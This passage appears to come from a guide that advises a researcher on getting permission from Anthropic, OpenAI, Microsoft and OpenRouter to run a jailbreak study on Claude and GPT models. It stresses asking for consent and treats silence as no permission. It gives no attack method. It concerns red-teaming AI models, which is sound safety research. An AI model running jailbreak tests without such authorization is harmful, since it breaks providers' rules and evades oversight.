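| Claude on Bedrock | An individual exception from AWS | Unknown | Only if Anthropic agrees too |
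| GPT on Azure | Nothing | No application needed | Probably, under Microsoft's testing rules |
| Government institutes | Nothing | No access for outsiders | No |

The booking program is the easier half because Defense Access is open to people who maintain free software, and the code is the researcher's own. Anthropic could approve the application before OpenRouter replies to the researcher's email. But the researcher would probably not qualify on Bedrock, since an individual is unlikely to have an exemption from data retention. Claude Platform on AWS is a better choice for someone who wants to keep paying through AWS. Daybreak Blue would also help, but only with OpenAI's older models.

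The jailbreak test requires more letters. The researcher should write to Anthropic first, because its consent is needed on every channel that sells Claude. The letter can include the four items OpenRouter asks for, plus the number of prompts and what the researcher will publish. The researcher can then send a copy to OpenRouter with a request to use only Anthropic's and OpenAI's own services. OpenAI should get a similar letter, since neither Blue nor OpenRouter's approval clearly counts as OpenAI's consent.

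If Anthropic doesn't reply, the researcher can't treat that as permission, even after passing the identity check for Defense Access. They could still run the GPT tests on Azure, where Microsoft's rules allow them without an application, and report any vulnerability to Microsoft. Those rules limit the harmful outputs to internal evaluation and reporting, so the researcher should ask Microsoft before publishing even the success rates. The researcher might have to report in the paper that they asked for permission to test Claude and never got an answer.
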